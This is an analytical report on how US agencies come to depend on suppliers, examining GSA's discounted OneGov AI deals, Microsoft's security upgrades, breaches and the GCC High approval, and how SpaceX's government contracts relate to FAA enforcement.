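GSA said in September 2026 that OneGov had saved $1.68 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI deals that gave about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. The AI savings come to about $400 for each person with access, roughly the price of two ChatGPT subscriptions at the old rate. GSA did not explain the calculation in the announcement, but the size of the figure suggests that it compared the deals with earlier list prices for the same access.

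Agencies were very unlikely to buy millions of subscriptions at those prices. Suppose an agency had planned to buy 1,000 subscriptions at $191 each and instead gave ChatGPT to all 10,000 of its staff for $1. It would have saved $1.91 million against the list price, but only $191,000 against its planned spending. The other 9,000 staff may benefit from the tool, but giving it to them saved no money. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, made a similar point in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, saying that a deal is good only if the buyer needs the product and pays less than it was willing to pay.

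Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimates that the discounts in its renewed agreement will save the government $1 billion. If that is 40 per cent of the list price, governments would pay Anthropic the remaining $1.5 billion. Over the agreement's roughly 26 months, that is nearly $700 million a year, about seven times what the Pentagon's July 2025 award could have paid the company annually. The forecast is uncertain, but the prospect of revenue on that scale helps explain why a developer might give its product away for a year.

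### Signs of dependence

A GSA official said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products by May 2026, giving about 3.4 million people access. Growth in use is better evidence of dependence than access, since many of those people may never have opened the tools. Anthropic reported that weekly users of Claude for Government had increased about eightfold since February 2026 and that usage in federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year, though it did not give a baseline.

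Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who criticised "regulation by contract" in military AI, thinks the main danger is habit. Even if the deals don't technically tie an agency to one product, staff store projects in it, learn how to prompt it and arrange their work around it. She said in a webinar that she "would weep" if she had to destroy her own Claude account. Staff who lose an approved tool may also turn to unapproved ones. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters survey in which 27 per cent of government professionals said they already used AI tools their organisation had not approved.

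Mike Horton, the Department of Transportation's acting chief AI officer until November 2025, feared technical dependence on suppliers. He told FedScoop that they wanted him to build "infrastructure and workflows" on their products, so that removing them would take too much time and effort once the price went up. According to MeriTalk, GSA officials were already looking for ways to keep later costs from rising in 2025, including making the deals longer than a year.

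The design of the first offers may have made this worse. An agency can use a model through the developer's own app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets the agency's software send requests to the model. With an API, the agency can build its own app and change the model behind it without retraining staff. Anthropic's first deal covered its apps, and the company says its October 2026 agreement is the first to discount every way of using Claude, including the API. So for a year, the cheapest way to use Claude was the one most likely to get staff used to a single product.

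The timing of the renewals also left agencies little time to find alternatives. Anthropic announced its new terms four days before the old deal ended. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that Google's deal expired on Sunday 15 November and that GSA's website did not show the extension until the Tuesday. An agency cannot test a rival product, get it through security review and train staff in a few days, so it would probably have accepted a much worse offer, at least for a while.

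### How easily agencies can leave

Agencies later got better terms than might be expected from Tillipman's March 2026 warning that the leverage they then had "will not survive renewal". OpenAI and Anthropic offered large discounts without requiring agencies to commit to any spending, so an agency can move its work to another model and stop paying. OpenAI also agreed to give GSA data on usage and savings and to review progress after a year, which should help officials negotiate the next deal. However, large private customers also negotiate discounts, so 50 per cent off may be a smaller concession than it appears.

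Competition is the main reason to doubt that agencies are trapped. GSA lists five AI suppliers, none with exclusive rights, and denies that OneGov creates lock-in. GSA's USAi platform lets staff use models from several companies and gives agencies tools to compare them. Developers also keep lowering the price of a given level of performance, so an agency content with last year's quality can often get it for less. But agencies tend to move to newer models and use them more, so their bills may rise even as prices fall.

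Until the end of February 2027, an agency can pay OpenAI or Anthropic for every token or give its whole staff Gemini for 47 cents. If agencies with large bills stay with OpenAI or Anthropic, either they think those models are clearly better or switching costs more than it saves. If many move to Gemini, habit matters less than Tillipman fears. Their choices will be harder to interpret if they expect Google to start charging by use in March.

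After President Trump ordered agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's Claude, several civilian departments cut it off within days. GSA's OneGov list of 1 May did not include Anthropic, even though a judge had suspended the order five weeks earlier. By August, Claude was back among the deals that FedScoop described as popular, and in October Anthropic said about 500 federal, state and local government organisations used it.

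Civilian agencies had used the $1 version of Claude for about six months, long enough for some staff to form habits, but they dropped it when ordered to. Like the Pentagon's switch, this is evidence against strong lock-in, but it gives little indication of how difficult or expensive the change was.

Claude's return is harder to interpret. Agencies took it back even though rivals cost a dollar or less, which suggests that staff did not regard the models as interchangeable. They may have preferred Claude's quality or missed what they were used to. Returning also cost almost nothing, because Anthropic kept its $1 price until the end of October. Wilkinson says that Anthropic's relations with civilian officials appear solid, and links to a report on a sole-source award (one made without competing bids) to Anthropic from the Department of Health and Human Services. The same department had been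 the first to take up OpenAI's $1 offer, so it was at least not tied to one developer.

### The Ask Sage protests

Ask Sage, whose software gives agencies access to language models, protested the $1 OpenAI and Anthropic deals on 15 August 2025. It filed the protests with GAO, Congress's auditor, which also hears complaints about federal contracts. Ask Sage argued that the price did not reflect normal commercial practice, would lock agencies in and would hinder later competition, and that the products did not meet government security requirements. It later filed a third protest, against the Google deal, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025). Ask Sage had a commercial interest in the outcome because it charges for access to AI and can't easily compete with a price of $1.

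GAO dismissed the first two protests on 18 December 2025 without considering whether any of this was true. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) explains that GSA had changed the price list in an existing contract with Carahsoft rather than awarding a new contract, and GAO does not normally review such changes. It makes an exception when a change goes beyond the scope of the original contract, but only an actual or prospective bidder for that contract can protest. Ask Sage sold its own products through Carahsoft, so it was a supplier to the contractor, not a bidder.

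Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) reports that Ask Sage's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, accused the government of using "exploitative loopholes". The accusation is unfair to GAO, which followed its earlier decisions, but Chaillan identified a real gap in the supervision of government buying. GSA changed the price of AI for the whole federal government by amending a reseller's contract. The small AI companies most likely to object often sell through the same reseller, and under the reasoning in these dismissals, GAO will not hear their protests. Congress or GSA's inspector general could still examine the deals.

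### Whether the deals affected regulators

Security reviews are the closest link between these deals and a supervisor's work. GSA negotiates the OneGov discounts and also runs FedRAMP, the programme that checks whether cloud services are secure enough for federal use. FedScoop reports that GSA began prioritising AI companies in these reviews, after which ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini for Government and Perplexity received authorisation at the "Low" level. ChatGPT's authorisation came several months after GSA began offering it for $1. GSA's current guidance allows agencies to buy services that are still under review.

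GSA had a conflict of interest, because a slow or negative decision by its own reviewers would have held back a programme its leaders were promoting. This gave the agency an obvious reason to hurry, though the administration also wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly regardless of price. A faster review is not necessarily a weaker one, and the conflict does not show that the reviewers lowered their standards.

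Regulators outside GSA had less reason to protect the deals. In September 2025, weeks after OpenAI and Google signed theirs, the Federal Trade Commission ordered both companies and several others to hand over information about how their chatbots affect children. An order for information is much milder than a fine, but it suggests that a $1 deal does not make a company immune from scrutiny. Anthropic's own $1 deal also did not protect it from exclusion six months later.

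The companies may also have used the $1 offers to seek lighter regulation. FedScoop notes that the deals followed months of effort by technology executives to influence policy by improving relations with the Trump White House.

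## Microsoft and the cost of leaving a government supplier

The OneGov AI deals are too recent to show how agencies behave after years with one supplier. Microsoft has a longer record with the US government, where millions of employees use Windows, Word and Outlook every day. In 2021 it offered agencies free security upgrades, and many agencies were soon paying for them. The government kept buying from Microsoft after a breach that federal investigators called preventable. It also approved another Microsoft product even though its reviewers could not judge how secure the product was.

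### How lock-in arises

Moving data makes leaving a supplier harder and more expensive. Files, emails and databases accumulate in formats that suit one company's software, and converting them takes time and can introduce errors. Cloud companies have also commonly charged customers for moving data out. One agency had to pay a contractor to regain ownership of its data when a contract ended, according to GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2024).

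A company that sells both software and cloud computing can use its software licences to make rival clouds more expensive. Suppose a rival charges $90 for servers that cost $100 on the company's own cloud, but the company raises its software licence from $50 to $100 for anyone who uses the rival. The customer would then pay $190 in total with the rival and $150 with the company. In 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found signs that Microsoft's licensing could make its software cost more on competing clouds than on Azure, its own cloud, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

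Bundling software puts competitors at a disadvantage. Once an agency has paid for a package that includes security tools, anyone else's tool is an extra expense, even if it is better. Switching suppliers also means paying to retrain administrators who know the current system's settings. Security approvals limit the alternatives, since a supplier without one may need years to get it.

An agency can become locked in to a supplier even if its contract contains no restrictive terms. Officials told GAO that they had configured so much software for certain large cloud companies that changing provider would be prohibitively expensive.

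### The free security upgrades

Many federal employees had a Microsoft licence called G3. The G5 licence included advanced security tools, and its retail price was nearly 60 per cent higher. Agencies had resisted upgrading for years, partly because they already bought similar tools from other companies.

The SolarWinds attack, discovered in late 2020, gave Microsoft its opportunity. Russian hackers had stolen data from several agencies, partly by exploiting a flaw in a Microsoft product. The White House wanted the company to include its advanced security tools in existing licences. In ProPublica's November 2024 investigation of the deals, an executive said that giving the tools away permanently was out of the question. Microsoft instead offered them free for up to a year. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also pledged $150 million in technical services, and consultants installed the tools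 at agencies and trained staff.

The consultants mattered because even free software takes work to install, and few agencies had taken up an earlier free trial of a single auditing tool. Microsoft made the upgrade easy to accept by doing that work, but an agency that later wanted to leave would have to pay for equivalent work itself.

Former salespeople said every Pentagon customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, began paying for G5 when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. Many civilian agencies did the same. The sales teams also advised customers to drop competing security products, which they called redundant. Executives at two competitors, Trellix and Proofpoint, said their companies lost federal business as a result.

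Suppose an agency pays $10 million a year for G3 and $4 million for other companies' security tools. G5 costs $16 million a year, so the agency would not normally buy it. If it accepts the free year, however, it drops the other tools, and reinstalling them later would cost $8 million. Returning to the old arrangement would then cost $22 million in the first year, so keeping G5 can become the sensible choice.

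| Choice | Free year | Next three years | Cost of returning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the offer | $14 million | $42 million | None | $56 million |
| Accept, then pay for G5 | $10 million | $48 million | None | $58 million |
| Accept, then go back | $10 million | $42 million | $8 million | $60 million |

Refusing the free year is cheapest over four years, but once the agency has accepted it, paying for G5 is cheaper than going back. The free year saves the agency $4 million, which may look like a good deal to an official who has to balance this year's budget. The table leaves out differences in security, and an agency might reasonably pay $2 million more for better protection.

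Steve Faehl, the security leader for Microsoft's federal business, said agencies kept the upgrades because they worked well. He said the agencies had never promised to buy them and were free to use other suppliers. He described the offer as a response to an urgent request from the administration. The Pentagon said it had tested products from several companies but declined to name them.

The renewals alone don't show whether customers were trapped, because satisfied customers renew too. The evidence about Microsoft's intentions is stronger. Three people who worked in sales said a vice-president had asked for forecasts of which customers would start paying once the offer ended. Microsoft replied that companies in nearly every industry make forecasts. Most of ProPublica's eight sources were anonymous, and Karan Sondhi, who spoke on the record, now works for Trellix. But the plan the sources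 described made commercial sense, and Microsoft did not deny hoping for paid renewals.

The offer also avoided competitive bidding. Microsoft treated the consultants' work as a donation and the software as a "100% discount" on existing contracts. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, thought the free software might break the rule against gifts from contractors, though he knew of no case that had applied the rule this way.

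Microsoft first told ProPublica that the White House had reviewed the offer for antitrust concerns. Tim Wu, then President Biden's adviser on competition, said he had spoken only briefly by phone with the company's president, Brad Smith, and had approved nothing. Microsoft then withdrew its statement. Wu said Anne Neuberger, the security official who had requested the offer, had pushed him to take the call. Pressure from a government customer had reached the office responsible for competition policy, although there is no sign that it stopped an antitrust case.

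### The 2023 breach and its consequences

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyberattacks.

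When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, the company's identity system issues a digital pass signed with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a key from 2016, so they could sign their own passes. Microsoft had planned to retire that key in March 2021 but did not. That year, after a large cloud outage, it stopped replacing such keys by hand before it had an automatic method ready. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it work for company and government accounts too. Together, the two failures gave the hackers access to almost any account on the service.

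The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had bought Microsoft's G5 licence, which included a log of access to individual mailboxes, and its staff had written their own alert to detect unusual activity in that log. Customers on cheaper licences could not see the log. British victims also lacked access to it, which made it harder for the UK's cyber security agency to check what Microsoft told it.

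G5's tools were useful, as Faehl claimed, but the State Department had paid extra for the logs that let it discover Microsoft's own failure. The board said cloud companies should stop charging for such logs, as Microsoft had recently done.

The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It found that other major cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. It also criticised Microsoft for publishing, in September 2023, a probable explanation of how the key was stolen and not correcting it until March 2024, long after the company learned it had no evidence for that explanation. Microsoft cooperated fully with the review and promised to put security "above all else".

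The board could only make recommendations. It urged Microsoft's leaders to publish a plan for reform and to consider delaying new features until security improved. It also wanted the government's cyber security agency to check the major cloud companies every year and publish the results. A House committee questioned Brad Smith on 13 June 2024, at a hearing titled *A Cascade of Security Failures*. In January 2025, as ProPublica reported, one of Biden's last executive orders directed the government to reduce the risks that had followed from the 2021 offer. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members the same month, along with those of other Homeland Security advisory committees.

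Agencies kept using Microsoft's products. In May 2024, Senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt complained that the Pentagon was "doubling down on a failed strategy" by increasing its dependence on the company. Less than two years later, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic within a week after it refused a contract term. The Pentagon treated the companies differently partly because the administration had changed and the dispute with Anthropic had become political. But excluding Microsoft would also have been far more disruptive, because agencies could replace Claude much more easily than the system that handles their email and logins.

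### The approval of GCC High

Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. The Justice Department had already approved and installed it when FedRAMP, GSA's security review programme, received it for review in April 2020. Other agencies could also use it during the review, and Microsoft sold it to defence contractors such as Boeing.

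Reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data moved between its servers and where it was encrypted, starting with only the email service as a test. By October 2023 they had spent 480 hours and held 18 technical sessions but still lacked adequate diagrams, and FedRAMP ended the review. Members of the team told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail. Microsoft blamed the absence of a standard for drawing the diagrams and said it had found other ways to provide the information.

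The Justice Department then took Microsoft's side. The department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, criticised FedRAMP's work at a meeting in December 2023. She had approved GCC High, and removing it would have been expensive and technically difficult for the department. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says there was "absolutely no connection" between the job and her decisions.

A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024. His team managed to examine only two of the product's many services and found basic problems with how Microsoft looked for and fixed vulnerabilities. In an internal summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture", but also warned that refusing authorisation "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". FedRAMP authorised the product on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a notice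 to agencies about the unknown risks.

The reviewers gave existing use as a reason for approval, which is unusually direct evidence that dependence can weaken a government's supervision of its supplier. Microsoft said it had never received these findings, but its representative in the review, John Bergin, called them "pretty damning" when ProPublica read them to him.

FedRAMP had a reasonable argument for conditional approval. A refusal would not have immediately removed GCC High from the agencies, and the conditions gave reviewers a continuing right to ask for improvements. Microsoft says it has met the conditions, but FedRAMP now has only about two dozen employees to check this. GSA says the programme's role is to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves, "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". Many agencies lack the staff to make that decision well.

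They also have to rely on outside assessors whom the supplier pays. According to a former reviewer, two such firms, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos denied that it would approve a product it could not fully examine.

### What lock-in costs

GAO's 2024 study covered 11 IT projects in six randomly chosen agencies. Five of the agencies had encountered restrictive licensing. Three had to buy licences again to use software in the cloud, and three had a supplier that required or encouraged them to run its software on its own cloud. GAO did not name the suppliers in its findings, and the sample was too small to represent the whole government.

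No agency could say how much more it had paid. Officials told GAO that they had seen few such practices and that the effects had not been significant. They may be right, but they had little basis for judging, because none of the agencies had fully assigned responsibility for looking for the problem. GAO had given the Pentagon similar advice in 2023. GAO's record lists that recommendation as open and says the department planned to issue guidance by the end of June 2026.

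The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has committed $4.7 billion to Microsoft over five years, according to NetChoice (2025), a trade association whose members include Google and Amazon. GAO found that the VA committed more than $21 billion to IT contracts over fiscal years 2022 to 2024, or about $7 billion a year. Microsoft's contract, at about $940 million a year, would therefore equal roughly 13 per cent of that annual spending, though the periods differ and the VA may not spend the full amount.

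Lock-in depends on whether another company had a realistic chance of winning the contract. The contract's size does not prove lock-in, because the VA has a very large workforce that needs software. NetChoice argues that agencies often hold "zombie competitions", in which they follow the rules but the existing supplier always wins. NetChoice's members would gain if agencies reopened these contracts, so its claim needs support from bidding records.

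### Britain's case against Microsoft's market power

The CMA can impose rules on a technology company after designating it as having "strategic market status", meaning substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity. On 31 March 2026 it decided not to seek this status for Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud infrastructure, which surprised lawyers, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. The two companies had announced changes to give customers more choice. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, listed the government's focus on growth among the factors behind the decision. In October the CMA reviewed the changes and concluded that further action was possible, according to its page on *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

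The CMA was tougher on Microsoft's business software, opening an investigation in May 2026 and proposing a designation on 16 October. More than one million British businesses and public bodies use the products (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*). The CMA must make a final decision by 13 February 2027, and has said that considering a designation "does not assume any wrongdoing". Later rules could cover cloud licensing, AI features and security software, among other subjects (EconoTimes, 2026, *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision*).

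The British state also relies heavily on Microsoft, but its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is prepared to act against the company. One likely reason is that the CMA can change Microsoft's licensing terms without interrupting email service. FedRAMP's main sanction was to refuse approval, which would have hurt the agencies as well as the supplier. Regulators of an indispensable company probably need penalties that leave its service running.

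### What carries over to AI

Replacing a frontier model is usually easier than replacing an email or identity system. If an agency uses the model through an API, its engineers can send the same requests to two models, compare the answers and move one task at a time. An identity system controls logins to almost everything else, so a mistake while replacing it can lock out a whole department.

| Source of lock-in | Email and identity systems | Frontier models |
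|---|---|---|
| Data | Years of mail, files and user accounts | Little for simple requests, but more for saved projects and agents' memory |
| Technical work | Reconnecting most of an agency's software | Changing the API connection and retesting prompts |
| Staff skills | New tools for everyone | Small if staff keep the same app, larger if the app changes too |
| Bundling | Security tools included with office software | AI assistants included with office software |
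| Security approval | Few suppliers for sensitive data | Few suppliers for secret data |

Retesting can still take a lot of work, because prompts that staff have adapted to one model may not work properly on another. If an agency has 300 automated tasks and each needs two days of checking, the change takes 600 working days, or nearly three years of one person's time. That is manageable for a large department, and AI coding agents could do part of it. These agents might also make it cheaper to leave Microsoft, by converting old files and rewriting the software that depends on its systems.

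Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a customer's own examples, makes it harder for an agency to switch developers. The agency can reuse its examples with a new developer if it kept them, but it has to repeat the training and the tests.

Agents are even harder to replace. An agent that processes benefit claims needs accounts in several databases, permission to change records and a memory of unfinished cases. If the developer's platform holds all of these, changing the model means rebuilding the agent and getting it approved again. An agency can reduce the problem by keeping the permissions, memory and logs in its own systems.

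The Pentagon's quick move away from Claude suggests that lock-in was still fairly weak in early 2026, though the department already had agreements with other developers. An agency that needs a model for classified work and has only one approved supplier would be in much the same position as the Justice Department was with GCC High.

Even if Microsoft let agencies choose among several developers' models inside its Copilot assistant, they would still depend on Microsoft for the product itself. An assistant that reads emails, calendars and files works best when it connects easily to the software that holds them, and the CMA is examining this kind of integration. In September 2025 GSA announced that agencies with G5 could have Copilot free for up to 12 months. This resembles the 2021 offer, but the upgrade now starts from G5.

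AI would become like the cloud case if agents kept their memory and permissions on developers' platforms, if assistants worked properly with only one company's office software, or if few models had security approval. A long lead by one developer would have a similar effect, because agencies would have no comparable alternative. GSA also lets agencies buy AI services that FedRAMP is still reviewing, so by the time a review ends, a tool could again be too widely used to reject.

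Agencies could protect themselves by demanding the right to keep their prompts, training examples and logs when they change suppliers, and by testing a second model before each renewal. They would adopt useful contract terms sooner if they shared them with each other. But officials at GSA, the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the VA told GAO that they were not prepared to share what they had learned from buying AI, because their policies did not require them to collect it.

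## SpaceX as supplier to the state and holder of its licences

SpaceX, the rocket company Elon Musk founded in 2002, became a giant partly because the government bought from it, whereas Microsoft was a giant long before federal agencies came to depend on its cloud software. NASA, the US space agency, paid almost half the cost of developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket and Dragon capsule and then ordered flights on them. The armed forces later became large customers too. SpaceX also needs licences from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for its commercial launches, so the government can stop launches by a company that carries its astronauts.

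### How NASA became an anchor customer

In August 2006 NASA agreed to pay SpaceX up to $278 million to develop a rocket and capsule that could take cargo to the International Space Station. The space shuttle was due to retire in 2010, which would leave the station about 40 metric tons short of supplies over the following five years, according to GAO's *Commercial Partners Are Making Progress, but Face Aggressive Schedules* (2009).

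NASA used a Space Act Agreement, its version of an Other Transaction agreement. According to *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services*, NASA's history of the programme (Hackler 2014), the agreement listed 22 milestones, such as design reviews, engine tests and demonstration flights, each with a fixed payment and a stated test of success. NASA paid only after its staff had confirmed the result, but the money could then reach SpaceX within three days. If a milestone cost more than expected, SpaceX had to pay the difference.

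Under its traditional development contracts, NASA paid the full cost plus a fee, so it bore the overruns. Fixed payments for milestones capped its losses. NASA had agreed to pay a second company, Rocketplane Kistler, up to $206 million. When that company failed to raise enough private money, NASA ended the agreement in October 2007 and offered the remaining $170 million to Orbital Sciences.

The development money made SpaceX's rocket less risky for private investors, but a new rocket also needs buyers. In December 2008 NASA ordered 12 cargo flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion, nearly six times the development award, although Falcon 9 had not yet flown. The order gave SpaceX predictable income while it built the flight record that satellite owners look for. Satellite owners' orders then helped pay for the factories and launch pads that SpaceX also used for NASA's flights. Gwynne Shotwell,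 SpaceX's president, told NASA's historians that without the agency's support the company would be "limping instead of running".

Falcon 9 cost about $400 million to develop, whereas a model based on NASA's usual way of working predicted between $443 million and $4 billion. The saving was therefore roughly 10 to 90 per cent, which is too wide a range to tell how much of it came from the form of the agreement.

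NASA ended up paying SpaceX more than the fixed price. Once the shuttle was close to retirement and President Obama had cancelled the programme meant to replace it, NASA had few other ways to supply the station. Congress approved another $300 million for commercial cargo, and NASA's payments to SpaceX under the 2006 agreement reached $396 million, 42 per cent above the original ceiling. SpaceX spent $454 million of its own. The extra public money bought more tests, which NASA paid for because it could no longer risk a failure. By 2011, in Hackler's account, the cargo companies were "too important to fail". That year the House Science Committee (2011) complained in a briefing paper that NASA had spent over $1.25 billion on commercial cargo without a demonstration flight to the station. Dragon arrived there in May 2012.

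NASA had a similar problem transporting astronauts. After the last shuttle flight in July 2011, it relied on Russia, which charged between $21 million and $82 million per round trip (NASA Office of Inspector General, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program*, 2016). In September 2014, NASA awarded SpaceX $2.6 billion and Boeing $4.2 billion to develop and fly crew capsules (IEEE Spectrum, *NASA Gives All-American Space Taxi Contracts to Boeing, SpaceX*). In 2019, NASA's inspector general estimated that a seat would cost $55 million with SpaceX, $90 million with Boeing and $86 million with Russia (*Here's How Much NASA Is Paying Per Seat on SpaceX's Crew Dragon*). At those prices, flying a crew of four with SpaceX instead of Russia would save NASA $124 million.

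Boeing's contract also had a fixed price, but NASA paid almost $300 million more than agreed, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Worries About Commercial Crew Schedule, Says NASA “Overpaid” Boeing*. Boeing still fell years behind. Its capsule first carried astronauts in June 2024, but NASA brought it back without them because of safety concerns and returned them on SpaceX's Dragon. NASA had paid for two suppliers to avoid relying on one, but it ended up depending on SpaceX for crewed flights.

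### Military launches and Starshield

Until 2015 the Pentagon depended on United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which was the only company the Air Force had certified to launch its most valuable satellites. SpaceX, which had sued for the right to compete, won certification that year. In April 2025 the Space Force expected to order 54 launches in its next round and to give SpaceX 28 of them, worth about $5.9 billion.

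SpaceX also sells satellites and communications services to the government under the name Starshield. Reuters reported in 2024 that the company had signed a $1.8 billion contract in 2021 to build a network of spy satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office. The Space Force signed its first Starshield contract, worth up to $70 million, in 2023. Much of this work is secret, so the public figures are probably incomplete.

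| Date | What the government bought | Value |
|---|---|---|
| August 2006 | Development of a cargo rocket and capsule | $278 million, later $396 million |
| December 2008 | 12 cargo flights | $1.6 billion |
| September 2014 | Crew capsule and flights | $2.6 billion |
| April 2021 | Development of Starship as a Moon lander | $2.9 billion |
| 2021 | Spy satellites, as Reuters reported | $1.8 billion |
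| April 2025 | 28 military launches, expected | $5.9 billion |
| May 2026 | Space Force contracts | $6.45 billion |

The last figure comes from *SpaceX awarded $6.45B in Space Force contracts ahead of IPO* (kamal, 2026).

In 2025 SpaceX carried out 11 of the 12 US national security launches and all five American missions to the space station, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). The company's share prospectus, the S-1, shows that the US government provided about $3.9 billion of its $18.7 billion revenue that year, or 20.9 per cent, down from 25.2 per cent in 2023 (24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026)).

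These totals include the AI company xAI and the social network X, which SpaceX has since acquired. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) puts their combined revenue at $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. If they earned at the same rate in 2025, the government provided about 25 per cent of SpaceX's other revenue that year. SpaceX has needed the government less as its Starlink internet service has grown, although the government's dependence on SpaceX has not lessened.

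### Launching without clearance

On 9 December 2020 SpaceX launched a prototype of Starship, the rocket it is developing to succeed Falcon 9. The FAA had refused the company's request for a waiver to "exceed the maximum public risk allowed by federal safety regulations", according to SpaceNews. An FAA inspector at the Texas site warned the company before the flight (Fox Business' *SpaceX ignored multiple FAA warnings about December Starship launch*). SpaceX staff assumed that the inspector lacked the latest information, according to confidential documents described by Gizmodo Australia (2021). The rocket exploded on landing but injured nobody.

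The FAA suspended any testing at the site that could affect public safety until SpaceX had investigated and the agency had approved the company's corrective actions, but it did not fine SpaceX. On 2 February 2021, 55 days after the launch, the FAA disclosed the violation and approved the next flight (Levin and Bachman 2021, *SpaceX lacked FAA approval for launch that ended in fireball*). Jared Zambrano-Stout, a former FAA official, said there seemed to be "no repercussions", in a post quoted by Spaceflight Now's *FAA approves Starship test after saying SpaceX violated safety rules*.

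After SpaceX violated its Starship licence, the rocket was allowed to fly from March 2021 only when an FAA inspector was present. Musk soon had to postpone a launch because the inspector could not arrive in time, as Scientific American reported. But SpaceX is not publicly known to have lost any government business over the violation, and in April 2021 NASA chose Starship to land astronauts on the Moon.

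### The proposed fines

The FAA did later propose fines. In February 2023 it proposed a penalty of $175,000 because SpaceX had launched in 2022 without first submitting data used to calculate the risk of a collision in orbit (FAA (2023)). On 17 September 2024 it proposed another $633,009 for two launches in 2023 (FAA (2024)). For the first launch, SpaceX had used a control room the agency had not approved and skipped the readiness check required two hours before liftoff, and the FAA proposed $175,000 for each violation. For the second, it proposed $283,009 because SpaceX had used an unapproved propellant farm (*FAA plans to fine SpaceX $630,000 for alleged launch violations*).

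Musk called the fines "lawfare" and threatened to sue (Einhorn, 2024, *Musk slams FAA fine on SpaceX, threatens to sue for ‘regulatory overreach’*). SpaceX argued that the FAA's space office lacked the resources to review licensing material on time (Patton, 2024, *SpaceX Responds to Proposed FAA Fine*). The complaint has some merit, since SpaceX had applied for approval of the changes before the launches. But if a company may fly whenever a decision is late, the licence does little to constrain it.

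It is not publicly clear whether SpaceX paid the $633,009. At a confirmation hearing in January 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Sean Duffy, President Trump's nominee for transportation secretary, to commit to reviewing the penalties. Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, promised a review, as Skift reported.

### Licensing since 2025

Starship exploded in January 2025 and again in March, dropping debris through busy airspace near Florida and the Caribbean. The FAA allowed the March flight while its review of the first explosion was still open, after SpaceX said it had taken 11 corrective actions (Roulette (2025), in *US FAA closes one of two SpaceX Starship probes*). After one explosion, a pilot low on fuel declared an emergency and flew 283 passengers through a designated debris zone to reach an airport. The FAA grounded the rocket during its investigations, but Vogell, Philip and Waldron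 (2026), in *We’re Too Close to the Debris*, found that neither the agency nor Duffy had sought to suspend or revoke Starship's licence, which the law permits when public safety requires it.

It did so again in May 2026, after a Starship booster failed on its way back from a test flight. SpaceX led the investigation under FAA supervision (Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026)). The agency closed its review on 13 July, 52 days after the flight, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026). In September it licensed Starship's first flight into orbit (Aviation Week's *FAA Clears SpaceX For Starship 14 Flight*).

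The last column below shows each fine as the time SpaceX took to earn that amount from the US government in 2025, at about $446,000 an hour.

| Event | FAA's response | Fine proposed | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch without clearance, December 2020 | Tests suspended, inspector required | None | None |
| Missing collision data, August 2022 | Civil penalty | $175,000 | 24 minutes |
| Unapproved changes, June and July 2023 | Civil penalties | $633,009 | 85 minutes |
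| Explosions, January and March 2025 | Starship grounded, investigations | None known | None |
| Booster failure, May 2026 | Starship grounded, investigation | None known | None |

An explosion during a test is not in itself a violation, so the absence of fines in 2025 and 2026 does not show that the FAA ignored an offence. In May 2026 the Space Force awarded the contracts within about a week of the booster failure, while the FAA was still investigating and had Starship grounded.

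### Whether reliance softened enforcement

Legal limits on penalties are a simpler explanation for the small fines than fear of losing a supplier. The FAA said it had set the 2024 amounts under guidelines fixed by statute. It would have taken 138 penalties of $283,009 to equal 1 per cent of SpaceX's 2025 government revenue. The FAA treated Boeing similarly. After a panel blew out of one of Boeing's airliners in January 2024, the agency proposed $3.1 million in fines for hundreds of quality problems and for interference with safety officials, and said that this was the most the law allowed. The comparison shows how little a fine could achieve against either company, but it cannot rule out favouritism towards suppliers in general, because Boeing is also a major government supplier.

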